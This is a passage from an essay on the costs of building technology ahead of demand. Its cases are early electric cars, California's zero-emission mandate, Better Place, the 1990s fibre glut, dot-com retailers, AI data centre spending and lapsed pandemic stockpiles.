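By contrast, a lack of access to electricity held back private electric cars in the 1910s. Taalbi and Nielsen, who studied more than 36,000 car models sold between 1895 and 1942, write in Scientific American that electric cars in the 1910s had an average range of about 90 miles per charge. They report that these cars cost more than petrol cars, but not more for the performance they offered. *Infrastructure killed the electric car* (Bakker, 2021) summarises their result that electric cars might have reached 68% to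 79% of the market if the grid had developed 20 years earlier. That estimate is rather too precise, since makers of petrol cars would surely have reacted to a stronger rival. In reality, Detroit Electric, the best-known American maker of electric cars, built 13,000 cars between 1907 and 1939 (IEEE History Center, 2025), or about 400 a year.

Early electric vehicles did well where limited range and the lack of public charging mattered little. Many city delivery firms ran electric trucks into the 1920s because the trucks could charge at their depots every night, and the firms cared more about cost and reliability than about range.

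One of the petrol car's worst features was the hand crank, which electric starters began to replace in 1912. A starter needs a durable battery, and Kirsch and Mom remark that the batteries in the early cabs would have been as useless for starting a petrol engine as for driving a cab. Better batteries therefore improved the electric car but also removed one of the main reasons to choose it over a petrol car. Adner and Kapoor found the same effect in chipmaking, where research on lenses for a new machine also improved the old one. An investor in 1900 who was sure about batteries but unsure about cars would have done better to back a battery maker, which could sell to makers of both electric and petrol cars.

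### California orders electric cars

On September 28, 1990, the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator, adopted a rule that became known as the zero-emission mandate. Zero-emission cars had to make up 2% of each large carmaker's sales in the state from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. A company that fell short could pay $5,000 for each missing car.

*The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate* (Collantes and Sperling, 2008) reconstructs the decision from public records and about 50 interviews. Shortly before the decision, the board's staff had concluded that electric cars offered little promise, because lead-acid batteries were too expensive and gave too little range. A General Motors (GM) prototype, the Impact, changed their minds. GM unveiled it in January 1990 and claimed that it could travel 124 miles on one charge, and officials who test-drove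 it were extremely impressed. GM's chairman, Roger Smith, said in a speech that the company was about two-thirds of the way to a marketable product, and that the batteries would need replacing every 20,000 miles at a cost of about $1,500. Many people later remembered the speech as a promise to sell the car.

The staff estimated that an electric car would cost $1,350 more than a petrol car, and $3,500 more at worst. They did not study how many people would buy one. GM expected the Impact to make up about 0.5% of its sales, a quarter of what the mandate required for the first year. At the hearing, board member Andrew Wortman warned that owners would have to spend $3,000 to $4,000 on new batteries every 15 months. He moved to drop the mandate, but nobody seconded the motion.

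Nor did the original program deal specifically with charging, as the board admitted in 1996 in its *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking*. (The European Union later had similar trouble with its AI Act, which relied on technical standards that nobody had finished.)

By then the board had asked four battery experts whether the technology would be ready for 1998. They answered that only improved lead-acid and nickel-cadmium batteries would be, and that better types might reach commercial production in 2000 or 2001 if nothing went wrong. In March 1996 the board cancelled the requirements for 1998 to 2002 and kept the 10% requirement for 2003. Its main argument was that a large number of poor electric cars could "poison" the market, and that a failed launch would set the program back by far more than a five-year postponement would. The board was right to compare a delay with a harm that would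 be hard to undo, but it had no figures for how likely or how lasting that harm would be.

In return, seven carmakers agreed to put up to 3,750 electric cars with advanced batteries on the road and to sell cleaner petrol cars across the country. In its press release, *Consumer Driven Electric Vehicle Introduction Adopted by ARB*, the board assured Californians that the state would have more than 800,000 electric vehicles by 2010. At the time, about 1,200 were registered there. In 2001 the board loosened the rule again, requiring 4,450 to 15,450 cars starting in 2003 (*California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline*, 2026). The original 10% requirement would have meant roughly 100,000 a year, judging by the board's estimate of 50,000 for the 5% stage.

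The promise of cleaner petrol cars fits Adner and Kapoor's findings best. They found that when a new chip-printing machine was late, the whole industry moved its research money back to the old one as a last resort to keep progress going. Similarly, when electric cars were late, California's regulator got cleaner air from better petrol engines, which made petrol cars stronger competitors to electric ones. Carmakers also brought out hybrids, which could fill up at any petrol station. Kapoor says hybrids gained market share much faster than electric cars, which still lacked places to charge.

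Some people dispute that the mandate came too early. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *Will California's second zero-emissions car mandate avoid the failures of the first?* (2022), blames its failure on industry disinformation and officials who lost their nerve. Some people who wrote to the board in 1996 alleged that carmakers and oil companies were secretly working together.

Regardless of the lobbying, the battery shortage was real. The most advanced supplier was expected to make 20,000 battery packs a year by 2001, less than half of what the mandate would have required that year. But battery makers base their plans on the orders they expect. The board admitted that some firms that had counted on the 1998 deadline might go out of business, and that others might doubt the board's commitment. Nobody can know how fast batteries would have improved if the deadline had held.

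GM put its car into production as the EV1. According to The Henry Ford's *1997 General Motors EV1 Electric Coupe*, GM built 1,117 between 1996 and 1999 and only leased them to drivers. The museum adds that GM decided there were too few enthusiasts for large-scale production and had recalled all the cars by the end of 2003. WardsAuto puts the development cost at half a billion dollars, or about $450,000 for every car built. Drivers in California paid $399 a month. According to the museum's *General Motors' EV1*, the US government certified the range at 79 miles, well short of the 124 miles Smith had announced for the prototype.

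### Better Place and its battery stations

Shai Agassi, a former software executive, thought he could get round the weaknesses of batteries. His company, Better Place, would let drivers charge at home or at work for short trips and, on longer journeys, swap the empty battery for a full one at a station in a few minutes. Israel looked ideal because it is small and densely populated, petrol was expensive, and the government supported the plan. *Trailblazing Israeli electric car company to close* (Federman, 2013) reports that the company raised about $850 million in roughly five years. Agassi promised 5,000 cars on Israel's roads by the end of 2011 and predicted that most cars sold there in 2016 would be electric.

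When Better Place filed for liquidation on May 26, 2013, it had about 1,000 cars in Israel. Including Denmark, it had sold about 1,300, according to BEST Magazine's *Battery swapping initiative gone better place*. Investors had put in about $650,000 for each car sold. In court the company listed assets of $9.5 million, while Renault, the French carmaker that had built its cars, was claiming €65 million from it, according to *EV Charging Enterprise Better Place Goes Bankrupt* (Diem, 2013).

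Agassi saw that a complement was missing and built it himself, but his stations also needed cars with removable batteries. Only Renault supplied them, and it offered a single model, a saloon. Other carmakers had little reason to redesign their cars for a network with so few customers, and the lack of other compatible cars gave drivers little reason to join. Less than a month before the bankruptcy, Renault's chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, said that battery swapping was not the future of electric cars.

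California's regulator had listed most of these difficulties in 1996, when a member of the public suggested battery swapping to make up for short range. It cited the lack of a standard battery pack, the expense of a large stock of batteries, and drivers' reluctance to accept a battery that a stranger might have mistreated. It thought swapping could work for fleets but probably not for the general public, and that, as far as it knew, nobody had ever tried it with light vehicles. But New York's cab company had swapped batteries every day a century earlier, and had avoided all three difficulties because it owned the cabs, the batteries and the stations. The Chinese carmaker Nio now has similar control, since it makes the cars and runs the swapping stations they use.

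Size was the other problem. A driver can't rely on a swapping network until it covers most of the country, so Better Place had to build nearly all of it for its first customers. It had 38 stations in Israel, according to GBH's *Can Captain Sunshine Save the Israeli Electric Car Dream* (2013), or about 26 cars for each. (Smithsonian Magazine's *One Ambitious Electric Car Venture Just Tanked, But Zero-Emissions Vehicles Aren't Dead* gives only 21 stations.)

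Customers paid roughly $300 to $500 a month, so a thousand of them brought in $3.6 million to $6 million a year, before the cost of electricity and staff. Interest at 5% on the money the company had raised would have been more than $42 million a year. Even the 5,000 cars Agassi had promised would have brought in only about $30 million. A project should normally wait if its first-year benefit is that far below the interest on its cost.

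Electric cars had a small market by 2012. Nissan sold 26,000 of its electric Leaf that year, fewer than it had hoped, and Tesla delivered 4,900 of its Model S in the first quarter of 2013 and made its first profit. Buyers of these cars could manage with a socket at home. Other makers failed even though their cars needed no special stations either. Coda, in Los Angeles, had forecast sales of 10,000 to 14,000 in its first year and sold about 100. A battery still cost as much as a new petrol car. But a company could survive in this market if it did not first have to build stations across a whole country.

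Building chargers early can work when towns add them one at a time. *Technology Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision* (2022) examined 422 Norwegian municipalities between 2010 and 2017, including some that had no charging station at the start. Its results suggest that early stations led more people to buy electric cars, partly by easing their fear of running out of charge. A town that builds one charger too many loses only the price of that charger, and its chargers can serve many makes of car.

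### Was the early mandate worth its cost?

Defenders of California's mandate argue that its missed targets hardly matter, because it produced patents, engineers and later rules. Economists call inventions prompted by a price or a rule *induced innovation*. If the argument is right, the mandate may have made electric cars practical sooner than they would otherwise have been, and the usual way of calculating a timing cost would overstate the loss from acting too early.

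The board itself made this case in 1996. It wrote that adopting the mandate had signalled to developers that zero-emission cars were part of its plans, and that significant advances had followed. But the board was defending its own policy, and GM's prototype, the Impact, inspired the mandate rather than resulting from it. GM had shown the car almost nine months before the board adopted the rule. The mandate may still have helped to turn the prototype into a car that people could lease. Some of Collantes and Sperling's interviewees recalled that the car's supporters inside GM welcomed the mandate because it helped them justify more spending.

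GM now takes a similar view of its own car, the EV1. *Driving the future, then and now* (Perkins, 2026), an article by a company writer, credits it with the first heat pump for climate control in a car and with brakes that combined friction with energy recovery by the motor. GM's current electric cars use descendants of both. This is believable, since neither depends on a particular type of battery, but a carmaker celebrating an anniversary isn't a neutral judge. The list also doesn't show that the lessons were worth what GM spent. To break even at 5% interest, half a billion dollars spent around 1996 would have had to save GM about a billion by late 2010, when it launched its next plug-in car, the Chevrolet Volt. GM also lost part of the benefit by cancelling the EV1, which its president now considers a mistake, according to a headline in The Autopian, *GM President Admits Cancelling The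 EV1 Was A Mistake*.

Patents would be better evidence than recollections if somebody compared the right groups. The mandate first applied to seven large carmakers, while medium-sized ones had until 2003 and small ones were exempt. If the seven's lead over the others in electric-car patents grew after 1990, the mandate would be part of the reason. A general rise in such patents would be weak evidence, because the most important invention did not come from the mandate. The lithium-ion battery, which made today's electric cars possible, first went on sale in the early 1990s for camcorders and other portable electronics. The board's staff had partly expected this, since in 1990 they were counting on the electronics industry, along with the mandate itself, to produce something better than lead-acid batteries.

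The evidence that the mandate helped later regulation is firmer. The board had promised from the start to review the mandate every two years, and it amended the rule for decades without repealing it. When good batteries came, California already had a legal framework for requiring zero-emission cars, with credits that carmakers could trade. Legal Planet's *California's Electric Car Culture* (2024) describes how the state turned back to electric cars in 2012 after years of moving towards hybrids. Legislators starting from nothing would probably have needed several more years. The board could have gained this benefit while requiring far fewer cars for 1998.

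The 1996 agreement shows what a cheaper start might have looked like. Carmakers and officials could learn things from a few thousand cars with advanced batteries, driven by ordinary people, that would still be useful after the batteries had improved, and a failure on that scale would hardly have spoiled the market. In 1990 the board would have replied that carmakers did not invest in batteries unless forced to. It had some reason to think so, because over the previous two decades carmakers had repeatedly met emission standards they had called impossible. But those standards required cleaner versions of cars that people were already buying, while the mandate also depended on customers wanting a different kind of car, which the board could not control.

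## Dot-com networks and shops built ahead of demand

Telecommunications companies in the late 1990s had plenty of willing customers, unlike the makers of early electric cars. Internet traffic roughly doubled every year, faster than traffic on any other communications network. But the companies planned for much faster growth when they laid optical fibre, the glass strands that carry data as pulses of light. Most of the long-distance data carriers went bankrupt.

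### A growth rate that had expired

The companies believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The figure came from UUNet, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom that ran the largest internet backbone (the long-distance part of the network). According to Dreazen's *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, the figure first appeared formally in a 1997 paper by the firm Inktomi, which quoted UUNet's chief scientist, Michael O'Dell. The US Commerce Department repeated it in 1998, and UUNet's chief operating officer was still using a version of it in September 2000.

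The claim had once been roughly true. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001), a paper by two AT&T researchers, used what figures they could find to estimate that traffic on American backbones rose from about 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to 1,500 at the end of 1996, doubling about every 112 days. Web browsers and flat-rate prices had just turned the internet from an academic tool into a consumer service. From 1997 traffic grew about 100% a year, as it had in the early 1990s, and by the end of 2000 it had reached 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month. If it had doubled every 100 days since the end of 1996, it would have reached more than 37 million.

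Odlyzko (2010) explains in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, that the figure UUNet's executives gave mostly referred to the capacity of UUNet's own network, not traffic on the whole internet. Anyone who used it to forecast demand was treating the industry's construction as proof that customers would come.

Traffic that doubles every year grows 8-fold in three years, while traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 2,000-fold. If traffic doubled yearly, a company that had built for the faster rate would have about 250 times the capacity it needed at the end of the third year, and traffic would not fill its network until the eleventh. A year is 3.65 times as long as 100 days, so traffic would take 3.65 times as long as planned to reach any given level, and companies that built further ahead would wait longer. A company that built one year ahead would be a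 little over two and a half years early, and one that built three years ahead would be about eight years early.

Simple arithmetic showed that traffic could not have been doubling every three months. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that if it had done so since 1994, the average user would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night, by the end of 2000. Most users had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits a second, and they typically used them for less than an hour a day. Investors could also have read the growth figure of about 100% a year in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998), published in October 1998, some 17 months before technology shares began to collapse.

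The companies did have one excuse. Hecht's *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* reports that AT&T had published its traffic figures when it was a monopoly, but competition turned such figures into trade secrets, so no carrier knew the total traffic or how fast its rivals were growing. Honest estimates also differed. The consulting firm RHK thought traffic was growing by 200% a year, but even that rate would have multiplied it by only 27 in three years.

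Many investors also believed that new capacity creates its own traffic. Jack Grubman, an analyst at the bank Salomon Smith Barney, wrote in 1998 that people would fill any amount of bandwidth, as they fill an attic. Coffman and Odlyzko tested this idea against traffic records from JANET, the British academic network, which doubled the capacity of its link to America in May 1998. A press release said that users had quickly taken up the new capacity, but traffic had risen by less than a third in the daily records.

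### More capacity from the same glass

While companies were laying new fibre, engineers were greatly increasing the amount of data each strand could carry. Wavelength-division multiplexing sends several wavelengths of light down one fibre, each carrying its own stream of data. The first systems went on sale in 1996, when the busiest fibres carried 2.5 billion bits a second. In 1998, Hecht writes, the equipment maker Lucent promised hardware that would send 10 billion bits a second on each of 40 wavelengths, 160 times the 1996 figure. The owner of an old cable could now add capacity by changing the equipment attached to it, without digging up a street.

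Companies still laid large amounts of new fibre. Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, estimates that the miles of long-distance fibre rose fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, while multiplexing raised each fibre's capacity about a hundredfold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

Demand grew so little because the internet was still a small part of the long-distance network, and the rest was growing slowly. Odlyzko's shares and growth rates for 1997 are enough to reproduce his result:

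| Use of the US long-distance network | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size after four years (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Companies' private data lines and similar services | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

If the internet had doubled every 100 days instead, the total would have grown about 2,500 times, and a 500-fold expansion would have been much too small. James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3, cited that growth rate when he discussed the company's third-quarter 2000 results with analysts. He took it as proof that fibre could not keep up with demand, which would follow if the rate were right.

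Customers also lacked a complement, the "last mile" of fast cable between the long-distance network and their homes. By mid-2001 companies had spent $35 billion in two years on 100 million miles of fibre around the world, but only 5% of the fibre in the ground was in use, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) describes unused cable a few yards from the buildings it was meant to serve. Its owners had paid $1 million a mile or more for their networks and had no money left to connect the buildings.

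Not everybody agreed that there was a glut. *Is Fiber Glut Real?* (2001) reports that the consulting firm TeleChoice found more than 63% of the routes between major American cities at or near capacity. Both findings can be right, because the equipment on a route may be almost full while most of the strands in the same cable are dark, meaning that they have no equipment attached. Some dark fibre is worth laying, because once a company has paid for a trench, a few extra strands add little to the bill and let it expand later without digging again. But with so many dark strands available, any owner could add capacity for the price of the equipment, so nobody could charge much for it.

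### Why the builders could not wait

Fibre in the ground lasts for decades, unlike medicine in a warehouse, so an owner whose investors were willing to wait could have held it until traffic caught up. But these companies had borrowed. A speaker at an industry meeting in March 2001 put the dubious loans for new fibre at about $250 billion, and Noam (2006) says in *Fundamental instability* that the telecommunications industry accumulated more than $1 trillion of debt worldwide. Stock analysts had encouraged the rush by judging companies on the miles of fibre they owned.

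More traffic did not bring carriers more money. Dreazen reports that the price of bandwidth fell by an average of 65% in each of the two years before his article. If a carrier's traffic doubles while its price falls by 65%, its income drops by 30%. Customers on older contracts paid more than the market price for a while, which only delayed the loss of income.

The cost of adding long-distance capacity also fell, by 54% a year according to Noam. At that rate of decline and 10% interest, the rule for projects with known trends is to add capacity only if the first year's income would cover about 64% of the cost. This threshold is too strict for trenches, which don't get cheaper, but about right for electronic equipment. The analyst John Ryan called 1999 to 2001 "the drunken sailor years", in which network operators spent tens of billions of dollars on equipment they did not need.

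Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12 billion of debt. Interest at an assumed 10% would have been $1.2 billion a year. Odlyzko points out that the company's legitimate income from data services was still growing. WorldCom followed in July, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history, but it is a less useful example of bad timing because it had also committed about $11 billion of accounting fraud. Level 3 had believed the same forecast, and its shares lost more than 95% of their value. But a group led by Warren Buffett gave it another $500 million, and it began to buy weaker rivals.

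Estimates of the waste vary widely. The consultant Mark Bruneau compared what American carriers spent between 1997 and 2002 with what traffic growth had warranted, and found that they overspent by at least $70 billion, according to Mondaq's *FNUSA publishes report on the $70 billion fiber optic mistake*. Odlyzko, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), put the cost of unnecessary networks at $150 billion in America and another $50 billion elsewhere. Both estimates depend on a judgment about how much network was needed, so it isn't surprising that the American figures differ by about a factor of two.

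The satellite telephone company Iridium spent about $6 billion, launched its service in November 1998 and was bankrupt by August 1999. Private investors then bought it for $25 million, less than half a cent for each dollar spent, according to Caslon. The satellites later found a market, and in 2017 their owners began to launch a second generation. Gwern Branwen, in *Timing Technology*, blames the original failure on strange decisions by Iridium's backer, Motorola, so bad timing may not fully explain it.

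### Was the bubble worth it?

Iridium's new owners got a working satellite network for almost nothing. Buyers of fibre did well in the same way. EBSCO's *Fiber-optic industry* says that investors who acquired infrastructure cheaply found opportunities where the original investors had lost money. Users also gained because the price of a long-distance circuit fell by 50% to 70% a year between 1998 and 2003.

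This is why investors' losses are a poor measure of what a bubble costs society. Noam puts the worldwide fall in the industry's share values at $4 trillion. Most of that was the difference between a foolish price and a more sensible one, and people who sold in time kept the proceeds. The cost to society is the work and materials that went into networks that were built too early or that nobody needed.

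In an invented example, investors spend $10 billion on a network, go bankrupt and sell it for $1 billion. The buyer earns $3 billion from it, and users get service worth $8 billion more than they pay. (All amounts are in today's money.) The first investors lose $9 billion, the buyer makes $2 billion and users gain $8 billion, so society is $1 billion better off. The network may still have been premature. If building it five years later would have cost $4 billion and reduced the buyer's and users' benefits by only $1 billion, society would have gained $6 billion. Building early therefore had a timing cost of $5 billion, even though the network's total benefits exceeded what it cost to build.

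The economist Carlota Perez gives the best-known defence of such bubbles in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She argues that when a new technology spreads, speculators usually pay for the infrastructure in a frenzy, a crash ruins many of them, and the rest of the economy then puts the infrastructure to use over a long period. A New York Times editorial made a similar case in September 2001. It compared the optical networks with railways, telegraph lines and motorways, according to a summary by the Slashdot user securitas in *Putting The Fiber Glut In Historical Perspective*.

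*Introduction for Bubbles and Crashes* argues the opposite, that bubbles are inefficient and can harm the people caught up in them. Many of those people were amateurs. Customers of the online broker E\*Trade were over seven times more likely to trade with borrowed money than customers of Merrill Lynch, a traditional broker.

For fibre, the defence holds only if the frenzy produced something that ordinary investment would not have produced a few years later. That is doubtful, because a market that doubled every year would have attracted money without exaggerated growth figures. Odlyzko grants that the exaggerated rate made many people realise they were in a new environment, but he adds that the true rate would have led them to the same conclusion.

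Companies also spent much of the money in the wrong places. In Washington, D.C., they dug trenches next to fibre that a rival had laid the month before, until the mayor imposed a moratorium, as Gerena reported for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The second and third cables under a street are worth much less than the first, and none of these cables connected a house to fast internet. Fordahl (2002), in *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame*, found that connections to homes and businesses were still relatively scarce even as long-distance carriers collapsed. The bust then made it hard for any company to raise money. The industry's capital investment fell by half and its research shrank severely, and Dreazen thought it would be virtually impossible for a new fibre company to raise funds, however good its technology.

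Odlyzko thinks spare capacity was a key reason for the internet's success, because lightly used, high-capacity lines respond quickly and let people try new services. But this only supports building somewhat ahead of demand, and he says the economical way to do that is to add capacity a few months before anyone needs it. This evidence suggests that the fibre bubble left users with something valuable, though a smaller and later expansion would probably have left them with more.

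### Webvan, Pets.com and their successors

Online shops made the same mistake about speed. Most new products and services on the internet still took about ten years to reach a large part of society. Odlyzko remarks that any price would have been worth paying to be first in a market if the internet really had grown 16-fold every year.

Pets.com sold pet food online and spent about $300 million before its shares became worthless. Its investors were right that Americans would eventually buy pet food this way. Chewy, whose main business is the same, was worth about $30 billion in mid-2021. Webvan, which delivered groceries, also went bankrupt, and Branwen describes Instacart as a later attempt at the same business that aimed to avoid bankruptcy.

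The main change was in the number of customers within reach. Webvan built its own warehouses, whose costs hardly depend on how many people order. Suppose a warehouse costs $40,000 a day to run and earns $10 on each order before that expense, so it needs 4,000 orders a day to break even. In a city with a million households where one in twenty buys groceries online, each of those households would have to order from this one shop every 12 or 13 days. If half of all households buy online a decade later, each would need to order only about once every four months.

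Instacart also needed fewer customers, because it sends people to shop in existing supermarkets and could enter a city without building a warehouse first. This model depends on couriers and customers carrying smartphones, which Webvan could not have assumed. Better Place had the same weakness as Webvan because it relied on a national network of battery stations.

Timing doesn't fully explain which dot-com shops failed. Amazon sold online in the same years as Pets.com and survived, helped by investors who over time gave it far more money than Pets.com ever had. Many other dot-com shops failed with ideas that nobody has revived.

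### The comparison with AI data centres

Commentators now compare AI data centres with the fibre networks. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) reports that four of the largest American technology companies plan to spend roughly $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and their chips. Borrowing for AI has risen fivefold since 2023, and *Wall Street's AI Borrowing Binge Looks Like the Telecom Boom* (Thoelcke, 2026) compares it with the telecom debts of the 1990s. Electricity is a missing complement, and Sterling describes AI hardware sitting in warehouses for lack of it.

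*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) draws on a study of nearly 800 technologies, about 200 of which had a boom that required physical construction. Three in four of those booms ended in a bust, in which share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

So far, though, AI has more paying customers than the fibre companies did. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. To also cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64% a year, to about 2.7 times its current level. If it grew by only 40% a year, it would take almost three years to reach that level, and the data centres would be about one year early. A fibre company that planned three years ahead and believed UUNet's figure would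 have been eight years early.

But waiting a year for demand costs the owner of a chip much more than the owner of a cable. The difference depends on how long AI chips stay useful, which is in dispute. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, says that the chips physically last seven to nine years, that companies spread their cost over six years in their accounts, and that pessimists expect them to stay useful for only three. One pessimist, Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages, estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer.

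The two men are partly talking about different things. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that a chip can be economically obsolete while it still runs, because newer ones do the same work for less money. Zeoli thinks the hardware lasts longer than either side assumes, but agrees that a chip earns most of its money early. With fibre, by contrast, each improvement in multiplexing let an old strand carry more data.

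Suppose a chip could earn $100 in its first year and 30% less each year than the year before, and its owner retires it after six years. It would earn about $294 in all. If it spends the first two years in a warehouse because there is no electricity for it, its owner loses $170, or 58% of the total. A fibre that could earn the same amount every year for 25 years loses 8% of its total earnings if it goes unused for the first two.

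In *What will an AI crash look like?*, Nandlall (2026) expects that a crash like the fibre bust could leave utilities and infrastructure funds with cheap assets for the next phase of growth. That is plausible for buildings, cooling systems and power grid connections. But a buyer who waited several years for demand to recover, as an owner of dark fibre could, would have to fill those buildings with new chips.

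## Pandemic stockpiles that were allowed to lapse

Masks and medicines lose their value in storage, as unused AI chips do, and a government that stores them earns no income from them to pay for replacements. After the SARS outbreak of 2003 and a bird flu scare in 2006, governments in the United States and Canada bought supplies for a pandemic. They were right that one was coming, but when covid arrived in early 2020, most of the supplies had expired or were gone.

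These stocks lapsed in much the same way. After a scare, officials get money and buy a large stock at once. The goods begin to expire a few years later, but by then the scare is over, and maintaining the stock has to compete for money with schools and clinics that voters see every day. Nobody is alerted when the last usable mask expires, and the warehouse looks as full as before.

### A purchase that lasts five years

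An N95 is a fitted mask that blocks most airborne particles. The N95s that Canada's federal government bought in 2009 had a recommended limit of five years, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *National Emergency Strategic Stockpile (NESS) Management* (2021). With that limit, a government that wants to keep 50 million usable N95s has to replace 10 million every year. At an assumed price of $1 each, it would pay $50 million at the start and $10 million a year afterwards, plus storage. If it pays only the initial $50 million, it gets five years of protection. If the chance of a pandemic is 3% a year, the chance that one comes within those five years is about 14%.

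If the legislature will only ever provide $50 million, the government could buy 8.3 million masks and invest the remaining $41.7 million. At 4% interest, the investment would earn about $1.7 million a year, enough to replace a fifth of the masks every year indefinitely, as long as prices don't rise and storage is free. Spending all the money at once would buy 50 million masks, but they would last only five years. The larger purchase is more appealing to announce, but the smaller stock is far more likely to exist when the pandemic comes.

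If a government buys all its masks at once, they expire at the same time, and the legislature faces a sudden bill to replace the whole stock. Ordering 10 million a year avoids this, though the warehouse takes five years to fill. By then the yearly order is routine.

### California's mobile hospitals

In 2006 California's governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, asked for $400 million in one-time spending on emergency preparedness. California Healthline's *State Analyst Questions Emergency Preparedness Proposal* lists $100 million for about 7,200 ventilators, $53 million for antiviral drugs and $50 million for masks. The ventilators would have doubled the number in the state, according to the California Department of Finance (2006). According to a newspaper investigation quoted by CalMatters, California ended up with only 2,400 ventilators, along with 50 million N95 masks, kits for 21,000 extra beds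 and three mobile hospitals with surgery wards and X-ray equipment.

The three mobile hospitals had 200 beds each and cost $18.3 million. Restocking them and keeping workers ready to set them up cost another $1.7 million a year. Schwarzenegger's successor, Jerry Brown, cut that funding in 2011 (California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals*). He had inherited a $26 billion budget gap, about 15,000 times the amount he cut (Fox and Hounds Daily's *Brown's Decision on Funding Medical Supplies Understandable at the Time, Not Later*). That June, the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Save California's 'hospitals in a box'* (2011) warned that neglected hospitals would be "as good as useless" in a disaster, because staff would first have to recalibrate the equipment and update the medicines. Two years later, the head of the state's emergency medical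 agency told a Senate subcommittee that there was still no plan to maintain them (Idyllwild Town Crier, 2013).

The agency eventually turned the mobile hospitals into large tents without medical equipment and gave the ventilators to counties and local hospitals. Equipment dealers recalled that hospitals and nursing homes had resold many of the ventilators, and thought the buyers had probably shipped them abroad. This account comes from RedState's *CA Dismantled Its Mobile Hospital System, Ventilator, Respirator Stockpiles in 2011* (2020), a partisan article that relays Los Angeles Times reporting. It adds that 21 million masks were left in 2020, all expired. The state released these masks, but KFF Health News' *As California Taps Pandemic Stockpile for Bird Flu, Officials Keep Close Eye* describes only some of them as expired.

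The cut saved California about $15 million over nine years. Buying 50 million new N95s in 2020 would have cost $150 million, assuming a pandemic price of $3 each. New hospitals and ventilators would have added about $50 million at 2006 prices, if anyone could have delivered them, for a total of about $200 million.

That comparison makes the cut look worse than it was, because the $1.7 million a year was for the hospitals. Replacing the masks as they expired would have cost roughly another $10 million a year, or $90 million over the nine years. If the masks had the usual five-year life, the first were due to expire in about 2011, and restoring the $1.7 million would not have saved them. The ventilators weren't all lost either, since some presumably stayed in use in California.

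Nine years of upkeep for the hospitals alone would have cost nearly as much as a new set. The argument for paying it is that a maintained hospital could have opened at short notice in March 2020, when every other government was also trying to buy equipment. By the readiness formula, with the purchase price already spent and a hazard rate of 3%, the upkeep was worth paying if the hospitals would prevent a loss of more than about $57 million. It seems likely that 600 beds would do that in a pandemic, provided the state could also find doctors and nurses for them.

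### The federal masks that nobody replaced

The US government's Strategic National Stockpile also ran short of masks, but mainly because officials had used them. In 2006 Congress paid for 104 million N95s and 52 million surgical masks, according to a Bloomberg report that The Daily Wire quotes. The stockpile sent out 85 million N95s for their intended use during the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009 (The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*).

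The Washington Examiner's *Federal stockpile of N95 masks was depleted under Obama and never restocked* reports that a federally backed task force and the trade association of safety-equipment makers both recommended restocking. The association had an obvious interest in the sale, but the task force had less of one. Restocking at once would have been difficult because the pandemic had left manufacturers with a backlog of two to three years, but the government did not replenish the stockpile after the backlog cleared either.

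At $1 each, 85 million N95s would have cost about a seventh of the stockpile's annual budget of roughly $600 million, and replacing them as they expired would have cost about 3% of the budget each year after that. The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020) reports that officials put lifesaving drugs and equipment first. Money was scarce between emergencies, but more than $6 billion had been available for the response to H1N1, according to *Influenza Pandemic* (2011), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress.

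*The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, explains how the stockpile's budget worked. Managers first set aside money for fixed costs such as staff and security, then spent what was left on goods. A separate agency developed and bought new drugs against threats such as anthrax, but the stockpile had to pay to store them and replace them when they expired, so each new drug added to its yearly costs. Until 2018 the stockpile belonged to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and its officials said they could not request more money without taking it from other CDC programs.

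The stockpile couldn't afford everything, so its advisers recommended buying goods that were hard to get quickly on the open market and leaving out things like masks, which hospitals could order from any supplier. This is sensible for a flood or a local outbreak, but in a pandemic all hospitals need masks at once. The advisers should have asked whether masks would still be on sale during the emergency. The shortage was worse because hospitals and manufacturers kept as little stock as possible to save money, and because most of the goods came from abroad.

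The advisers did not meet from 2018 to 2020, while the department reorganised them, and the last annual review before covid described the stockpile as it stood in 2016. The inspector general suggests that the missing reviews left managers unable to identify what they needed. That is only part of the explanation, because earlier plans had concentrated on influenza and on chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, and the contracts they listed did not specifically include protective equipment. In August 2019, participants in a government exercise called Crimson Contagion found that factories would be unable to meet demand in an influenza pandemic and that countries would keep supplies for their own citizens. The department circulated its report on the exercise in January 2020, the month of the first American covid cases.

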